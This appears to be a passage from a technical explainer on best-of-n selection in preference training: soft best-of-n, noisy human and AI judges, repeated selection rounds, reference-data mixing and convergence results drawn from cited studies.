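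A lower temperature needs a larger pool. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the divergence is guaranteed to stay below 0.1 nats when the temperature λ is at least 1/ln(1 + 0.4n), where n is the pool size. This threshold is 1.05 for a pool of four, 0.50 for 16 and 0.30 for 64. Below it, the method may still select strongly, but the result may look more like plain best-of-n than like the reweighted distribution the developer wanted.

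### Why two settings control pressure better than one

With plain best-of-n, selection pressure can change only in steps, and the early steps are large. In the good-and-bad example with a perfect judge, the share of winners that are good rises from 75% with two responses to 94% with four. By adjusting λ with a pool of four, a developer can get any share between 50% and 94%.

Temperature also makes selection depend on how much better a response is, whereas plain best-of-n uses only the ranking. When the responses to a prompt differ only trivially, soft best-of-n picks almost at random, so the model barely changes.

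Aminian and colleagues derive a limit on the KL divergence from the reference model that involves both settings. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the divergence is at most

ln(n / (1 + (n − 1) × exp(−R/λ)))

The bound tends to ln n as λ approaches zero, so the pool size sets the limit, and to R/λ as n grows without bound, so the temperature sets it. The bound is loose. In the good-and-bad example with an unlimited pool, it allows 1.10 nats, while the true figure is 0.13. But it does mean that enlarging the pool can't make the model drift indefinitely.

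Verdun and colleagues illustrate the advantage of soft best-of-n with a model that has three possible outputs, the best of which appears only 5% of the time. They compare each method with the highest reward achievable at the same divergence. Plain best-of-n falls visibly short of that optimum until n is about 50, while soft best-of-n stays close to it at every n if λ is not too low.

The extra control is useful when the reward model is imperfect. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) trained small reward models on noisy preference labels and used them to select responses from a 1.4-billion-parameter model. In some runs, true quality under plain best-of-n rose and then fell as n increased. With a well-chosen temperature, soft best-of-n kept quality at its peak even with large pools. Aminian and colleagues also found that softer selection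 reduced the damage from a weak reward model at large n. When the reward model makes no errors, however, plain best-of-n is better according to their theory, because randomness then only causes good responses to be passed over.

The developer must also set λ, and finding its best value requires some measure of true quality, such as scores from a stronger but more expensive judge. Khalaf and colleagues therefore propose best-of-Poisson, a method with only one setting, which draws the pool size at random and returns the highest-scoring response. With an average pool size of 1.5, about 61% of pools contain a single response, so the pressure can be weaker than that of best-of-2. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the method comes within 0.007 nats of the best possible trade-off between reward and divergence. But like best-of-n, it uses only the ranking of the responses, so it cannot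 reduce the pressure when they score nearly the same.

### What a larger pool cannot fix

Training a model directly on a noisy judge's picks teaches it to match the noise too, so more data would not raise the 69% figure for a pool of four.

A more consistent judge would raise the chance of selecting a good response. Suppose a good response had nine times the weight of a bad one instead of three times, so that the judge chose wrongly in 10% of mixed pairs instead of 25%. A pool of four would then yield a good response 83% of the time, which the original judge could not achieve with any number of candidates. Asking the same judge several times about each pool can have a similar effect if its errors are independent. Another round of selection on the updated model can also raise the odds, though it reduces variety somewhat.

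A developer can also avoid the ceiling by training a reward model on the noisy picks instead of imitating them. With enough comparisons, the reward model can learn to score every good response above every bad one, even though good responses win only 75% of the comparisons. Best-of-n with that reward model then selects as a perfect judge would, and with a pool of four, the share of good winners rises from 69% to 94%.

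## How many responses can people and AI judges compare reliably?

The calculations for a noisy judge assume that the noise stays the same however many responses the judge sees. In the good-and-bad example, where the judge prefers a good response to a bad one 75% of the time, doubling the pool from four to eight raises the share of good winners from 69% to 72%. But if the longer list distracts the judge enough to lower that 75% to about 72%, the gain disappears. At 67%, the pool of eight yields a good winner only 65% of the time, less often than the original pool of four.

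Most of the evidence about people comes from survey research, where the items are words, phrases or pictures, not long answers.

### Pairs, best-worst choices and full rankings

People tend to agree more when they compare two items than when they score each one alone. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings both ways. On a scale where 1 means all the experts produced the same ranking, their agreement was 0.795 with comparisons and 0.697 with ratings from 1 to 5. Comparisons still produced more agreement when both methods used the same number of judgments.

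*Best-worst scaling improves measurement of first impressions* points out that comparing every pair of 50 items takes 1,225 trials. In best-worst scaling, the judge sees a few items at a time, usually four, and picks the best and the worst. This reduces the number of trials to about 50.

*What Makes Sentences Semantically Related?* (Abdalla, Vishnubhotla and Mohammad, 2021) shows how much a judge reveals by picking only the best and worst items in a list. If the judge picks A as the best of A, B, C and D, and D as the worst, then A beats B, C and D, while B and C both beat D. That settles five of the six pairs, leaving only B against C. In general, the two choices settle 2n − 3 of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n items, so the share falls as the list grows, from 7 of 10 pairs with five items to 13 of 28 with eight and 29 of 120 with 16.

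Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, compared the two methods on 3,207 English words and short phrases. Online workers either rated how positive each term was on a nine-point scale or picked the most and least positive of four terms. The researchers then randomly split each method's answers into two halves and checked how well the rankings from the two halves matched. The correlation was 0.98 for best-worst choices and 0.95 for ratings. The gap was much wider for positive phrases that contain a negation, such as "nothing wrong", with a correlation of 0.79 for best-worst choices and 0.17 for ratings.

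Best-worst scaling also reached a correlation of 0.95 with 30% as many annotations as the rating scale needed. That figure overstates the saving in effort, because each best-worst annotation requires reading four terms and making two choices, while each rating requires reading one term and making one choice.

Ranking a whole list is quicker than best-worst scaling but less stable. Liang, Glover and Hawkins (2026), in *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking*, asked about 200 people how important they found ten life values, such as benevolence and power. Half ranked all ten, and the other half answered 11 best-worst questions, each with five or six of the values. Everyone did the task twice within minutes. Agreement between the two attempts was 0.69 for best-worst choices and 0.47 for rankings, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. However,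 the best-worst survey took 8.6 minutes on average, compared with 4.6 for ranking, and asked about each value six times. Some of its reliability must come from that repetition, and the experiment does not show how reliable rankings would be if people spent the same time ranking the list more than once.

Rankings were least stable in the middle. The value in sixth place changed for 81% of people, compared with 54% for first place and 62% for last place. Some of these changes arose because a third of the participants saw the values described in different words the second time. The pattern is still useful for preference training, because a method that needs only the best response, or only the best and the worst, relies on the choices people make most consistently.

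### What happens as the list gets longer

In *Testing for the Optimal Number of Attributes in MaxDiff Questions*, Chrzan and Patterson (2006) ran three travel surveys with about 3,000 respondents in total. They randomly assigned people to best-worst questions with three to eight items. Within each survey, everyone answered the same number of questions. The table gives the time spent on those questions and the share of people who abandoned the whole survey.

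| Items per question | Survey 1 | Survey 2 | Survey 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | – | 207 s, 2.6% quit | 95 s, 3.2% quit |
| 4 | 220 s, 10.0% quit | – | – |
| 5 | 248 s, 13.5% quit | 292 s, 6.8% quit | 139 s, 0.7% quit |
| 6 | 279 s, 13.6% quit | – | – |
| 7 | 390 s, 14.9% quit | – | 138 s, 3.8% quit |
| 8 | – | 362 s, 5.5% quit | – |

Longer questions generally took more time, but dropout showed no consistent pattern and accuracy did not clearly suffer. In the second survey, Chrzan and Patterson used each person's answers to predict their first choice in a separate ranking task. The predictions were right 64% of the time with three items per question, 72% with five and 76% with eight. In the first survey, the number of items made no significant difference. Longer questions also collect more information, so better predictions do not prove that each choice was as careful as in a shorter question.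 Chrzan and Patterson also compared the noise in the choices and describe the differences as almost negligible, though their method did not allow a significance test. They recommend four or five items, mainly because shorter questions leave time for more of them. Sawtooth Software, which published the paper, sells software for surveys of this kind.

*How many choice sets and alternatives are optimal?* did find that noise depends on the length of the list, using a statistical model in which the size of the random error can vary with the number of options and questions. The best combination was six questions with five options each. If this dependence is real, the constant noise in the theory is only an approximation, even for short lists.

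Paid workers can become unwilling to compare larger groups before their accuracy falls. In *Human-powered Sorts and Joins* (2011), a study of databases that send small tasks to people online, workers sorted 40 squares by size. Combining several workers' answers gave a perfect order with groups of five and with groups of ten. But workers took up the tasks much more slowly when the groups were larger, and the researchers stopped a trial with groups of 20 because the tasks were still unfinished after several hours. Squares are an easy case because they have a correct order. When workers sorted animals by size, by how dangerous they were and by how well they belonged on Saturn, agreement fell as the question became vaguer.

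*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) compares groups with pairs in preference training. A handful of experts gave feedback for 21 minutes with an interface that showed pairs and for 21 minutes with one that showed groups. Their preferences were wrong 10.8% of the time with groups and 12.8% with pairs, and groups led to a better-trained agent in seven of ten sessions. The difference in errors is small, and the group interface also included tools for exploring the options, so the benefit may not come from group size.

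These results apply only partly to long written responses. People can read a life value or the name of a holiday activity in a second or two. MeasuringU's *How Hard Is It to Rank Items in Surveys?* estimates that ranking ten survey items takes just under a minute, with each extra item adding about five seconds. At 240 words a minute, a 300-word response takes 75 seconds to read, so nine of them take more than 11 minutes just to read. By then the labeler may have forgotten details of the first. Ranking nine long responses is therefore probably harder than ranking nine short items, and the advice to use four or five looks more like a maximum than a target.

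Of these studies, the one by Abdalla and colleagues used text closest in length to model responses. Each question showed four pairs of sentences, which could total 200 words. The correlation between halves of the data was 0.84, lower than the 0.98 that Kiritchenko and Mohammad found for single words and phrases. But Abdalla and colleagues collected about two answers per question, compared with ten in the earlier study, so the longer text may not explain the lower correlation.

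### When an extra response changes the choice between the others

The Plackett-Luce model also assumes that adding a response to the pool doesn't change the relative odds of the others. A response's chance of winning is its weight divided by the pool's total weight, and that total cancels when we divide A's chance by B's. Choice theorists call this assumption the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

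The Plackett-Luce model fails when responses are near-duplicates. Suppose a pool contains one good response and three bad ones that all give the same wrong explanation of why the sky is blue. If the good response has three times the weight of each bad one, Plackett-Luce gives it a 50% chance of winning, because the model treats each copy of the bad answer as another chance for the judge to choose wrongly. A judge who notices that the three bad responses are the same answer would pick the good one 75% of the time, just as in a comparison of two. With 15 copies of the bad response, the model's prediction falls to 17%, but this judge would still pick the good response 75% of the time.

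Models often repeat themselves when they answer a prompt many times. If the weak responses are similar, a large pool may favor a rare good response much more than the formula predicts. But if a pool of 16 contains only three distinct answers, the judge has only three real alternatives.

Adding a response can also change how the judge sees the others. Suppose A is accurate but long, B is short but vague, and the judge is torn between them. A third response, C, is as long as A but less accurate. C is clearly worse than A but not clearly worse than B, and its presence can make A look better. Consumer researchers call this the attraction effect. It cannot happen under Plackett-Luce, where adding a response can only lower the probability that each of the others is chosen.

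The third failure is choice overload: a judge given a long list may skim, choose by response length, or stop reading after finding an acceptable response. Skimming adds noise and pulls all the odds closer to even, as in the example of the pool of eight. Stopping early makes the effective pool smaller than n. A developer can check for all three failures by having the same judges compare A with B alone and then within a longer list, and seeing whether the odds between them change.

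### Two results for AI judges

An AI judge does not get bored, but two studies from 2026 appear to disagree about whether it copes with long lists.

In *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum*, Lo (2026) gave a low-cost OpenAI model lists of New York apartments that all met the renter's requirements. The model was told to minimize rent and to consider the commute only when rents were within $50 of each other. Its answers included the cheapest apartment 93.7% of the time when the list had 10 apartments, 72.4% with 20, 57.1% with 40 and 53.5% with 80.

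Part of this drop is expected because the model recommended five apartments at a time, and five random picks would include the cheapest half the time from a list of ten but only 6% of the time from a list of 80. The model still did far better than chance on the longest list, but a simple sorting program would have scored 100% at every length. The model's mistakes also became more expensive as the list grew. Its recommendations cost $111 a month more than the cheapest options when the list had ten apartments and $419 more when it had 80.

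In the other study, *Retriever-Free Retrieval* (Wan, Jünger and colleagues, 2026), a model was more accurate when it was given more candidates at once. Its task was to find the paragraph that answers a question. It output a probability that each paragraph was relevant, without writing any text. When it scored 200 paragraphs one at a time, the highest-scoring paragraph was correct for 47.8% of questions. Scoring them in batches of 50 raised this to 54.3%, and larger batches added little.

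Lo made the pool larger, which makes the best item harder to find. Wan and colleagues kept the pool at 200 and changed only how many candidates they showed the model at once. Both results can hold, because a judge may still search a given pool better when it compares the candidates side by side.

The tasks also differ in how much comparison can help. A rent of $1,900 means the same whether it appears alone or among 79 others, so a longer list only adds numbers to keep track of. Comparison can help more with relevance, which has no fixed scale. Wan and colleagues argue that a paragraph that seems relevant by itself gets a lower probability when a clearly better one is present, and that this makes the probabilities easier to compare.

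The form of the answer may matter too. Lo's model had to search the list and write down five choices, and could overlook an apartment. The retrieval model gave every paragraph its own probability. But it did even better, at 60.6%, when Wan and colleagues had it choose among all 200 paragraphs in a single multiple-choice question. So not every model fails on a long list. Lo tested only one model on lists of different lengths and did not establish why it failed.

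Judging chat responses is more like the retrieval task, because quality has no fixed scale either. UltraFeedback relied on the same idea when it had GPT-4 score four responses together. But a retrieval question usually has a few paragraphs that contain the answer and many that do not, whereas several responses from one model may differ only slightly. Responses can also be much longer than a paragraph. The retrieval result is encouraging for judging several responses at once, but it does not show that judging 50 at once would be sensible.

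One possible cause that Lo names but did not test is position bias, a tendency to favor items in certain places on the list. This bias seems to be mild in people. Chrzan and Patterson found that with five items per question, people chose the first item as "best" 24% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance, and that longer lists did not make the effect worse.

Suppose an AI judge would prefer a good response to a bad one 75% of the time, but position bias makes it double the weight of whichever comes first. It then picks the good response 86% of the time when that response comes first and 60% when it comes second, for an average of 73% if the order is random. Shuffling prevents the bias from favoring any particular response, but leaves the judge noisier. A developer can cancel the bias more fully by rotating the list so that every response appears once in every position, but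 for n responses this takes n calls to the judge instead of one.

### Scoring each response alone

None of these problems with long lists affects a reward model that scores one response at a time. It gives a response the same score, with the same error, in a pool of two or 200, so adding a response never changes the order of the others. Scoring n responses takes n evaluations, which can all run at the same time. Lo's result therefore gives no reason to keep n small when a reward model is the judge, although a larger pool is more likely to contain a response that the model overrates.

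Using the other responses to calibrate scores seems to have helped in the retrieval study, but a reward model that scores each response alone cannot do this. Scoring the same response again also gives the same number, so repetition does not average out the model's errors. People who score items alone are less consistent. When Kiritchenko and Mohammad showed workers the same term twice, the second rating differed from the first 37% of the time.

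### How many comparisons it takes

A judge that can reliably compare only two responses at a time can still pick the best of a large pool. Finding the best of n responses takes n − 1 comparisons, because each comparison eliminates one response and all but the winner must be eliminated. A knockout tournament takes about log2 n rounds, because each round halves the pool, and the comparisons within a round can run at the same time.

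Finding both the best and the worst of n responses takes 3n/2 − 2 comparisons when n is even. The first round compares the responses in pairs and splits them into winners and losers, so the best must be among the winners and the worst among the losers. Sorting all the responses takes more comparisons, and comparing every pair takes far more.

| Pool size n | Best only | Knockout rounds | Best and worst | Full order, by merge sort (at most) | Every pair |
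|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 8 | 7 | 3 | 10 | 17 | 28 |
| 16 | 15 | 4 | 22 | 49 | 120 |
| 64 | 63 | 6 | 94 | 321 | 2,016 |

All but the last column assume that judgments are consistent, but real judgments may not be. For example, one worker may prefer A to B and B to C, while another prefers C to A. *Human-powered Sorts and Joins* therefore avoids sorting methods that skip pairs and has workers rank small groups instead. Each ranking of five squares compares ten pairs, so 78 rankings cover all 780 pairs of the 40 squares.

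Fewer than n − 1 comparisons are sometimes enough if each one also reveals something about responses the judge has not compared. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to search for a user's favorite among 20 or 40 responses. The method represents each response as a list of numerical features and uses every answer to narrow down which features the user likes. It treats every answer as correct, so it can rule out responses quickly, but a mistaken answer does more harm.

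With a noisy judge, a knockout can also produce a better winner than a single choice from the whole list. In the good-and-bad example, a single choice from a list of 16 yields a good response about 74% of the time. If the same judge runs a knockout and makes independent errors in each comparison, the winner is good 74% of the time with four responses and 91% of the time with 16. The knockout does better because a bad response needs a separate error to beat each good response it faces, while a single error can let it win the whole list.

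The knockout's advantage depends on the judge's errors being independent from round to round. If a confident tone fools the judge by the same amount every time, a confident bad response gets the same boost in every round, and the knockout picks the same winner as the list. For a given n and judge, selection pressure therefore also depends on whether the judge chooses once from the whole pool or works through it in pairs, and on how much its errors repeat.

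## What happens when selection is repeated over many training rounds?

After training a model on the winners of one round, a developer can generate new responses with the updated model, have the judge choose again, and retrain. Selection pressure builds up with each round, and the pool size and the judge's noise determine how fast. If nothing constrains the model, it eventually produces only the highest-reward responses.

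### Five rounds of two equal one round of 32

Take a perfect judge and a model that learns the winners' distribution exactly. Let F be the probability that a response from the original model scores at or below some level of reward. One round of best-of-n changes that probability to F^n. The updated model generates the pools for the second round, so the same rule applies again and gives (F^n)^n, or F^(n²). After t rounds the probability is

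F^(n^t)

Running t rounds with pools of n responses would give the same result as a single round with a pool of n^t. Five rounds of choosing between two responses equal one round of best-of-32, and three rounds with pools of four equal one round of best-of-64. The single-round formulas still hold with n^t in place of n. After five rounds with pools of two, the model beats the original 97% of the time and has moved 2.50 nats away from it.

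Repeated selection also requires generating fewer responses. If every round uses the same number of training examples, five rounds of best-of-two take 10 responses per example, compared with 32 for one round of best-of-32. Later rounds need fewer responses because they start from a model that already avoids most of the weak ones. But the developer has to train the model five times.

The gains are largest where good responses are rare. If a model answers a hard question correctly 1% of the time, three rounds of best-of-4 raise that to 47%, the same as one round of best-of-64. A fourth round raises it to 92%.

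Goldberg and Deb's takeover time for genetic algorithms follows the same rule. Their formula gives the number of rounds t needed for n^t to reach N × ln N, where N is the population size.

### Why real training compounds more slowly

A real model rarely learns the winners' distribution exactly. When Gui and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the winners from pools of eight responses, it barely improved. Suppose each round moves the model only halfway, so that half of its outputs follow the winners' distribution and half follow its previous one. Five rounds of best-of-2 then leave 5.2% of outputs at or below the original median. One exact round of best-of-4 would leave 6.3%, so learning only halfway removes most of the compounding.

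Training data is also finite. A one-in-a-million response will probably not appear among 20,000 generated responses, so the judge cannot select it. Training on other responses may then make it even rarer.

Compounding also depends on which model generates the pools. If the original model generates them in every round, the developer only collects more examples of the same best-of-n distribution. A KL penalty measured against the original model in every round also limits compounding, whereas one measured against the previous round's model lets the changes add up.

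Finally, the judge must rank responses the same way each time. If it consistently overrates some responses, five rounds of best-of-2 selection favor them as strongly as one round of best-of-32 would.

### A noisy judge's ceiling applies to one round

In the good-and-bad example, at most 75% of winners can be good after one round with the noisy judge. Repeated rounds raise that share well above 75%, because each round starts from a better model.

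| Round | Noisy judge, n = 2 | Noisy judge, n = 4 | Noisy judge, unlimited pool | Perfect judge, n = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.5% | 69.4% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| 2 | 74.2% | 84.3% | 90.0% | 93.8% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 92.9% | 96.4% | 99.6% |
| 4 | 90.6% | 97.0% | 98.8% | 99.998% |
| 5 | 94.8% | 98.8% | 99.6% | over 99.999% |

Two rounds of comparing two responses work exactly as well as one round of comparing four with a perfect judge, and better with the noisy judge (74.2% against 69.4%). The figures for n = 2 match those for a knockout tournament in which the judge makes independent errors, because after four rounds each output is in effect the winner of a knockout among 16 responses.

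Once bad responses are rare, each further round leaves half of them with pools of two, 40% with pools of four, and a third with unlimited pools. Reaching a very low share of bad responses therefore takes only about 1.6 times as many rounds with pools of two as with unlimited pools.

Pool size matters much more when the best responses start out rare. In the earlier example, one response in 1,000 is outstanding and has 100 times the choice weight of each of the others. Outstanding responses make up more than half of the model's output after ten rounds with pools of two, three rounds with pools of 16, and two rounds with unlimited pools.

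### Where repeated selection ends

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the variance in choice weight shrinks towards zero when the model trains repeatedly on only its own selected outputs. Their one-round guarantee applies in every round, so the average choice weight rises each time by at least (n − 1)/n times the variance divided by the largest weight. Because the average can never exceed the largest weight, these gains must shrink towards zero, and so must the variance.

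In the good-and-bad example, the weights are 3 and 1, so the average starts at 2 and can rise by at most 1. With n = 2, the guarantee then implies that the variances of all the rounds sum to at most 6. The variance in the first round is 1.

If the original model gives the highest-reward responses some positive probability, the model converges to producing only those responses, in their original relative proportions. If two responses tie for the highest reward and one is originally three times as likely as the other, it will still be three times as likely at the end.

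The pool size n changes the target of a single round, but over unlimited exact rounds it affects only how fast the model approaches this final distribution. Repetition cannot add a response that the original model could never produce.

Repeated selection eliminates variance in reward. In principle, a thousand different poems could all survive if they tied for the top score. But a reward model with continuous scores will almost never produce an exact tie, so in theory each prompt ends up with a single response.

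Ferbach and colleagues tested this on a model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. In each round, the model generated 50,000 images and a simulated noisy judge selected 2,500 for retraining. When the reward was the probability that a separate classifier gave to "airplane", the model's output collapsed towards airplanes within ten rounds. In another test, the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it recognized. This reward targeted no particular class, but some classes still grew at the expense of others because the classifier was more confident about them.

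### Rounds as a KL penalty

With an unlimited pool, each round of noisy selection applies the factor exp(r) once more, so after t rounds the distribution is proportional to

p0(x) × exp(t × r(x))

where p0 is the original model's distribution. KL-penalized reinforcement learning has the same solution when β = 1/t. Ferbach and colleagues point out that this is surprising, because each round only imitates selected examples and never maximizes a reward directly. Five rounds correspond to β = 0.2, and ten to β = 0.1.

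For the four sky answers, with rewards of 2, 1, 0 and −1, the share of answer A rises from 25% to 64% after one round, 86% after two and 99% after five. Stopping after a few rounds therefore works like a KL penalty, even if the training loss does not contain one.

Selection pressure builds up much faster with a perfect judge than with a noisy one. When the reward is the logarithm of a response's percentile, the β that corresponds to best-of-n with a perfect judge falls from 1/(n − 1) after one round to 1/(n^t − 1) after t rounds. With two responses per round, β is 1 after one round and 1/31 after five. With a perfect judge, 1/β grows exponentially with the number of rounds, while with a noisy judge and an unlimited pool it grows by one per round. The two values of β are not directly comparable because they refer to different rewards.

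### Adding reference data

A developer can prevent collapse by adding data from a fixed source to the winners in every round. This is reference mixing, and the data may be human-written answers or samples from the original model. If the reference share is α, the next model is

α × reference distribution + (1 − α) × winners' distribution

Selection can multiply a response's probability by at most n, and winners make up only 1 − α of the data. Together they can multiply the probability by at most n × (1 − α), apart from what the reference data adds. If that product is below 1, growth cannot continue from round to round. This requires

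α > 1 − 1/n

Above this share, if training starts from the reference distribution, no response can become more than α / (1 − n(1 − α)) times as likely as it is in the reference data. With pools of four and 80% reference data, the limit is four times. Ferbach and colleagues express this limit as a bound on KL divergence, here 1.39 nats. They also prove that the average choice weight stays above that of the reference distribution, so mixing preserves some of the improvement.

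In their study of raters with varied tastes, Zhao and colleagues treat the pool size n and the share of reference data α as the two controls on the process. They prove that the same condition, α > 1 − 1/n, guarantees convergence to a single distribution whatever the starting model. Suppose two models differ in a share d of their probability. Each of the n responses in a pool adds at most d to the difference between their winners' distributions, so that difference is at most n × d. Mixing in reference data lowers this limit to n × (1 − α) × d. With pools of four and 90% reference data, the difference shrinks by at least 60% in every round.

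Ferbach and colleagues' earlier work already uses the Plackett-Luce rule, so its judge is noisy, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as noise-free and always picking the best response. Zhao and colleagues add the variation in taste and the proof of convergence with reference mixing.

The condition also limits the effect of small changes in the reward. With pools of four and 90% reference data, changing every reward by up to 0.1 can shift at most 1.7% of the model's probability, no matter how many rounds follow. With 80% reference data, the limit is 10%.

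Without reference data, an arbitrarily small change in reward can reverse the outcome. Suppose one answer has a reward of 1.00 and another 0.99. Repeated selection eventually leaves only the first, but if the second answer's reward were 0.02 higher, only the second would remain. This applies to very long runs, though. With an unlimited pool, a difference of 0.01 changes the ratio of the two answers by only 5% in five rounds, and a tenfold change would take about 230 rounds.

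### Is that much reference data necessary?

The guarantee has a large drawback. The table compares its result in the good-and-bad example, where half of the reference responses are good, with its result when only 10% are good.

| Pool size n | Reference share must exceed | Good responses in the long run, at that share | Good responses in the long run, with 10% reference data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 62% | 90% |
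| 4 | 75% | 56% | 92% |
| 16 | 93.75% | 52% | 93% |

A developer who followed the rule would get less improvement from a larger pool, because the extra reference data would outweigh the stronger selection. With pools of 16, training would barely improve the model.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In this example, the process settles at a single stable mix for any pool size and any positive reference share, because a higher share of good responses in one round always leads to a higher share in the next, but with diminishing returns.

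Zhao and colleagues' separate result for unlimited pools also suggests that the threshold is too strict. The threshold, 1 − 1/n, approaches 100% as n grows, which would leave no room for selected data. But they prove that with an unlimited pool, any positive reference share is enough if rewards are bounded and the reference distribution gives the highest-reward responses a positive probability. Language models usually meet the second requirement because they give every possible response of limited length a positive probability, unless the sampling method cuts off unlikely words. If responses can approach the best reward but never reach it, the theorem may require a minimum share.

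The finite-pool proof is strict because it assumes that any difference between two pools could change the winner. In a large pool with a noisy judge, changing one response usually has little effect on which response wins.

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, give a convergence condition that depends on how sharply the judge distinguishes between responses, not on n. For a nearly indifferent judge, who gives the best response at most 1.22 times the weight of the worst, a reference share above about 87% guarantees convergence for every pool size if preferences stay fixed. The rule based on n would require more than 98.4% for pools of 64. But as the judge becomes sharper, this condition soon becomes much stricter than the one based on n.

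Zhao and colleagues say it is an open question whether the process always converges when the share is below 1 − 1/n and the pool is finite. For developers, the threshold is best seen as a level that guarantees stability, though a much smaller share may be enough in practice.

### When groups of raters want different things

These convergence results assume that raters share one underlying reward, even if individual tastes vary around it. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) studies raters with conflicting preferences. Each selection uses the first of two reward functions with probability q and the second with probability 1 − q.

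If the pool is very large and each group strongly dislikes what the other favors, the model ends up producing both kinds of response, in shares close to q and 1 − q. In the extreme case, the pool always contains both groups' favorites, so raters from the first group, who make a fraction q of the selections, always pick a response of the first kind.

When the groups disagree less sharply, the shares can drift. Suppose the first group always makes 30% of the choices and the second makes 70%, and each group gives the other's favorites a reward 3 points lower than its own favorites. The first group's favorites then end up with between 26% and 32% of the output. If the two groups want nearly the same thing, the model ends up producing a compromise instead.

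Falahati and colleagues' interpretation of the mixture as a fair bargain between the groups holds only for large pools. Suppose a minority supplies 20% of the choices, and every rater picks one of their own group's favorites whenever the pool contains one. If the minority's favorites make up a small share a of the model's output, a pool of n responses contains one about n × a of the time. Their share in the next round is then roughly 0.2 × n × a, so it shrinks if n is below five and grows if n is above five.

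With pools of four, the minority's favorites therefore disappear. They settle at about 14% of the output with pools of eight, and at about 19% with pools of 16. In general, a small minority needs to make more than 1/n of the choices, where n is the pool size, for its favorites to survive. With pools of two, repeated selection works like majority rule, and the larger group's favorites eventually take over completely. A larger pool speeds up the loss of variety when everyone shares the same preference, but it can protect a minority when preferences conflict.

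The experiments only partly match the large-pool theory. Falahati and colleagues retrained an image model for 25 rounds on CIFAR-10 and measured how evenly its output covered the ten classes using entropy, which is 0 if every image belongs to one class and 2.30 if all ten are equally common. A single preference gave an entropy of 0.03, two equally common preferences gave 1.10, and five gave 1.69. But when one preference supplied 30% of choices and another 70%, the entropy was 0.04. An exact 30:70 mixture of two classes would have an entropy of 0.61, so the minority's class had almost vanished. Imperfect training or too small a pool could cause this.

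They also varied the pool size in a simplified simulation of 20 rounds, using pools of 16, 32, 256, 512 and 1,024. With 16 or 32 candidates, average reward rose more slowly and diversity fell more gradually than with the larger pools, whose curves were almost the same. This supports using the theory that assumes an unlimited pool when pools contain several hundred responses. Most preference training compares between 2 and 30 responses, and the simulation suggests that pool size still matters in that range.

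In a test closer to ordinary preference training, the researchers retrained Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small language model, for 30 rounds. Each round used 500 outputs for prompts from UltraFeedback, with one reward for helpfulness and another for safety. Selecting only for helpfulness made the model less safe, and selecting only for safety made it less helpful. Using each reward half of the time kept both helpfulness and safety competitive and preserved more varied wording.

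### When some raters are malicious

A group with different preferences may also be trying to damage the model. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025), a company pays users to make misleading choices on a rival's platform. With these users included, the lower bound on the change in average choice weight has two terms. Honest raters contribute a gain that depends on the variance of the true weights. Malicious raters contribute a gain or a loss, depending on whether the responses they favor tend to be better or worse than average.

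Both terms contain the factor (n − 1)/n, so in this bound a larger pool increases the influence of malicious and honest raters in the same proportion. Over many rounds, a large pool can help the malicious raters. Suppose 30% of raters in the good-and-bad example are malicious and prefer bad responses by 3 to 1. With pools of two, good responses win 60% of mixed pairs and eventually replace the bad ones. With an unlimited pool, the model improves faster at first but stops at 90% good responses. In this example, bad responses never disappear if the pool is larger than ten, for the same reason that a large pool preserves an honest minority's favorites.

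Wei and Zhang also conclude that adding real data is not enough to defend against such an attack. Their result is a lower bound on the model's quality, which can fall below the quality of the real data. This means the model is no longer guaranteed to improve, but it does not prove that the model will get worse. Reference data still limits the damage. If its share is above 1 − 1/n, the cap on how much more likely a response can become applies no matter who does the choosing.

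### When preferences follow the model

Raters' tastes may also change as they see more of a model's output. Wei and colleagues represent each response by a list of features, such as tone or topic, and each rater's preferences by how much they value each feature. After every round, these preferences move part of the way towards the average features of the model's latest output.

When raters' preferences stay fixed, the reward determines which responses survive. If their preferences instead shift toward what the model produces, any response with distinctive features can take over, provided it starts with a large enough lead. As the model produces that response more often, raters come to like it more and so select it more often. Comparing more responses at once speeds this up but does not change which response takes over, as long as that response starts with a large enough lead.

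Wei and colleagues illustrate this with another image model trained on CIFAR-10. When the simulated raters initially preferred airplanes, airplanes rose from about 10% of the output to more than 95% in 20 rounds. When they initially preferred cats, cats came to dominate the output instead. These results are weak evidence for the feedback itself, because preferences moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output in each round, so fixed preferences would have led to much the same results.

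In the same experiment, the share of airplanes rose at nearly the same rate with pools of ten as with unlimited pools, passing 90% by round 20 in both cases. It rose more slowly with pools of two.

Enough reference data again leads to a single outcome, whatever the starting preferences. The theoretical condition for this is very strict when judges are sharp. At the sharpness used in the experiment, selected data would have to make up less than one part in ten billion of the training mix. In practice, the classes stayed close to equal even when selected data made up 10% of the mix, whether raters started out preferring airplanes or cats. When the mix was half selected and half reference data, airplanes leveled off at around 50%.

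The content of the reference data matters as well as its share of the mix. In one test, Wei and colleagues wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to make up at least 8% of the output. With 50% reference data spread evenly over the ten classes, all four were below 8% after 20 rounds. When the reference data was weighted towards those four classes, a 33% share was enough to keep each of them above 8%.

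## What does a model gain and lose when it is trained only on the winners?

In theory, a model trained only on winners copies their distribution exactly, and each further round compounds the effect of selection. Language models trained this way do score higher in practice, but they fall well short of matching that distribution, and their answers often become less varied. Few experiments compare different pool sizes, so it is hard to say how much of the lost variety is due to pool size.

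### Rejection sampling fine-tuning

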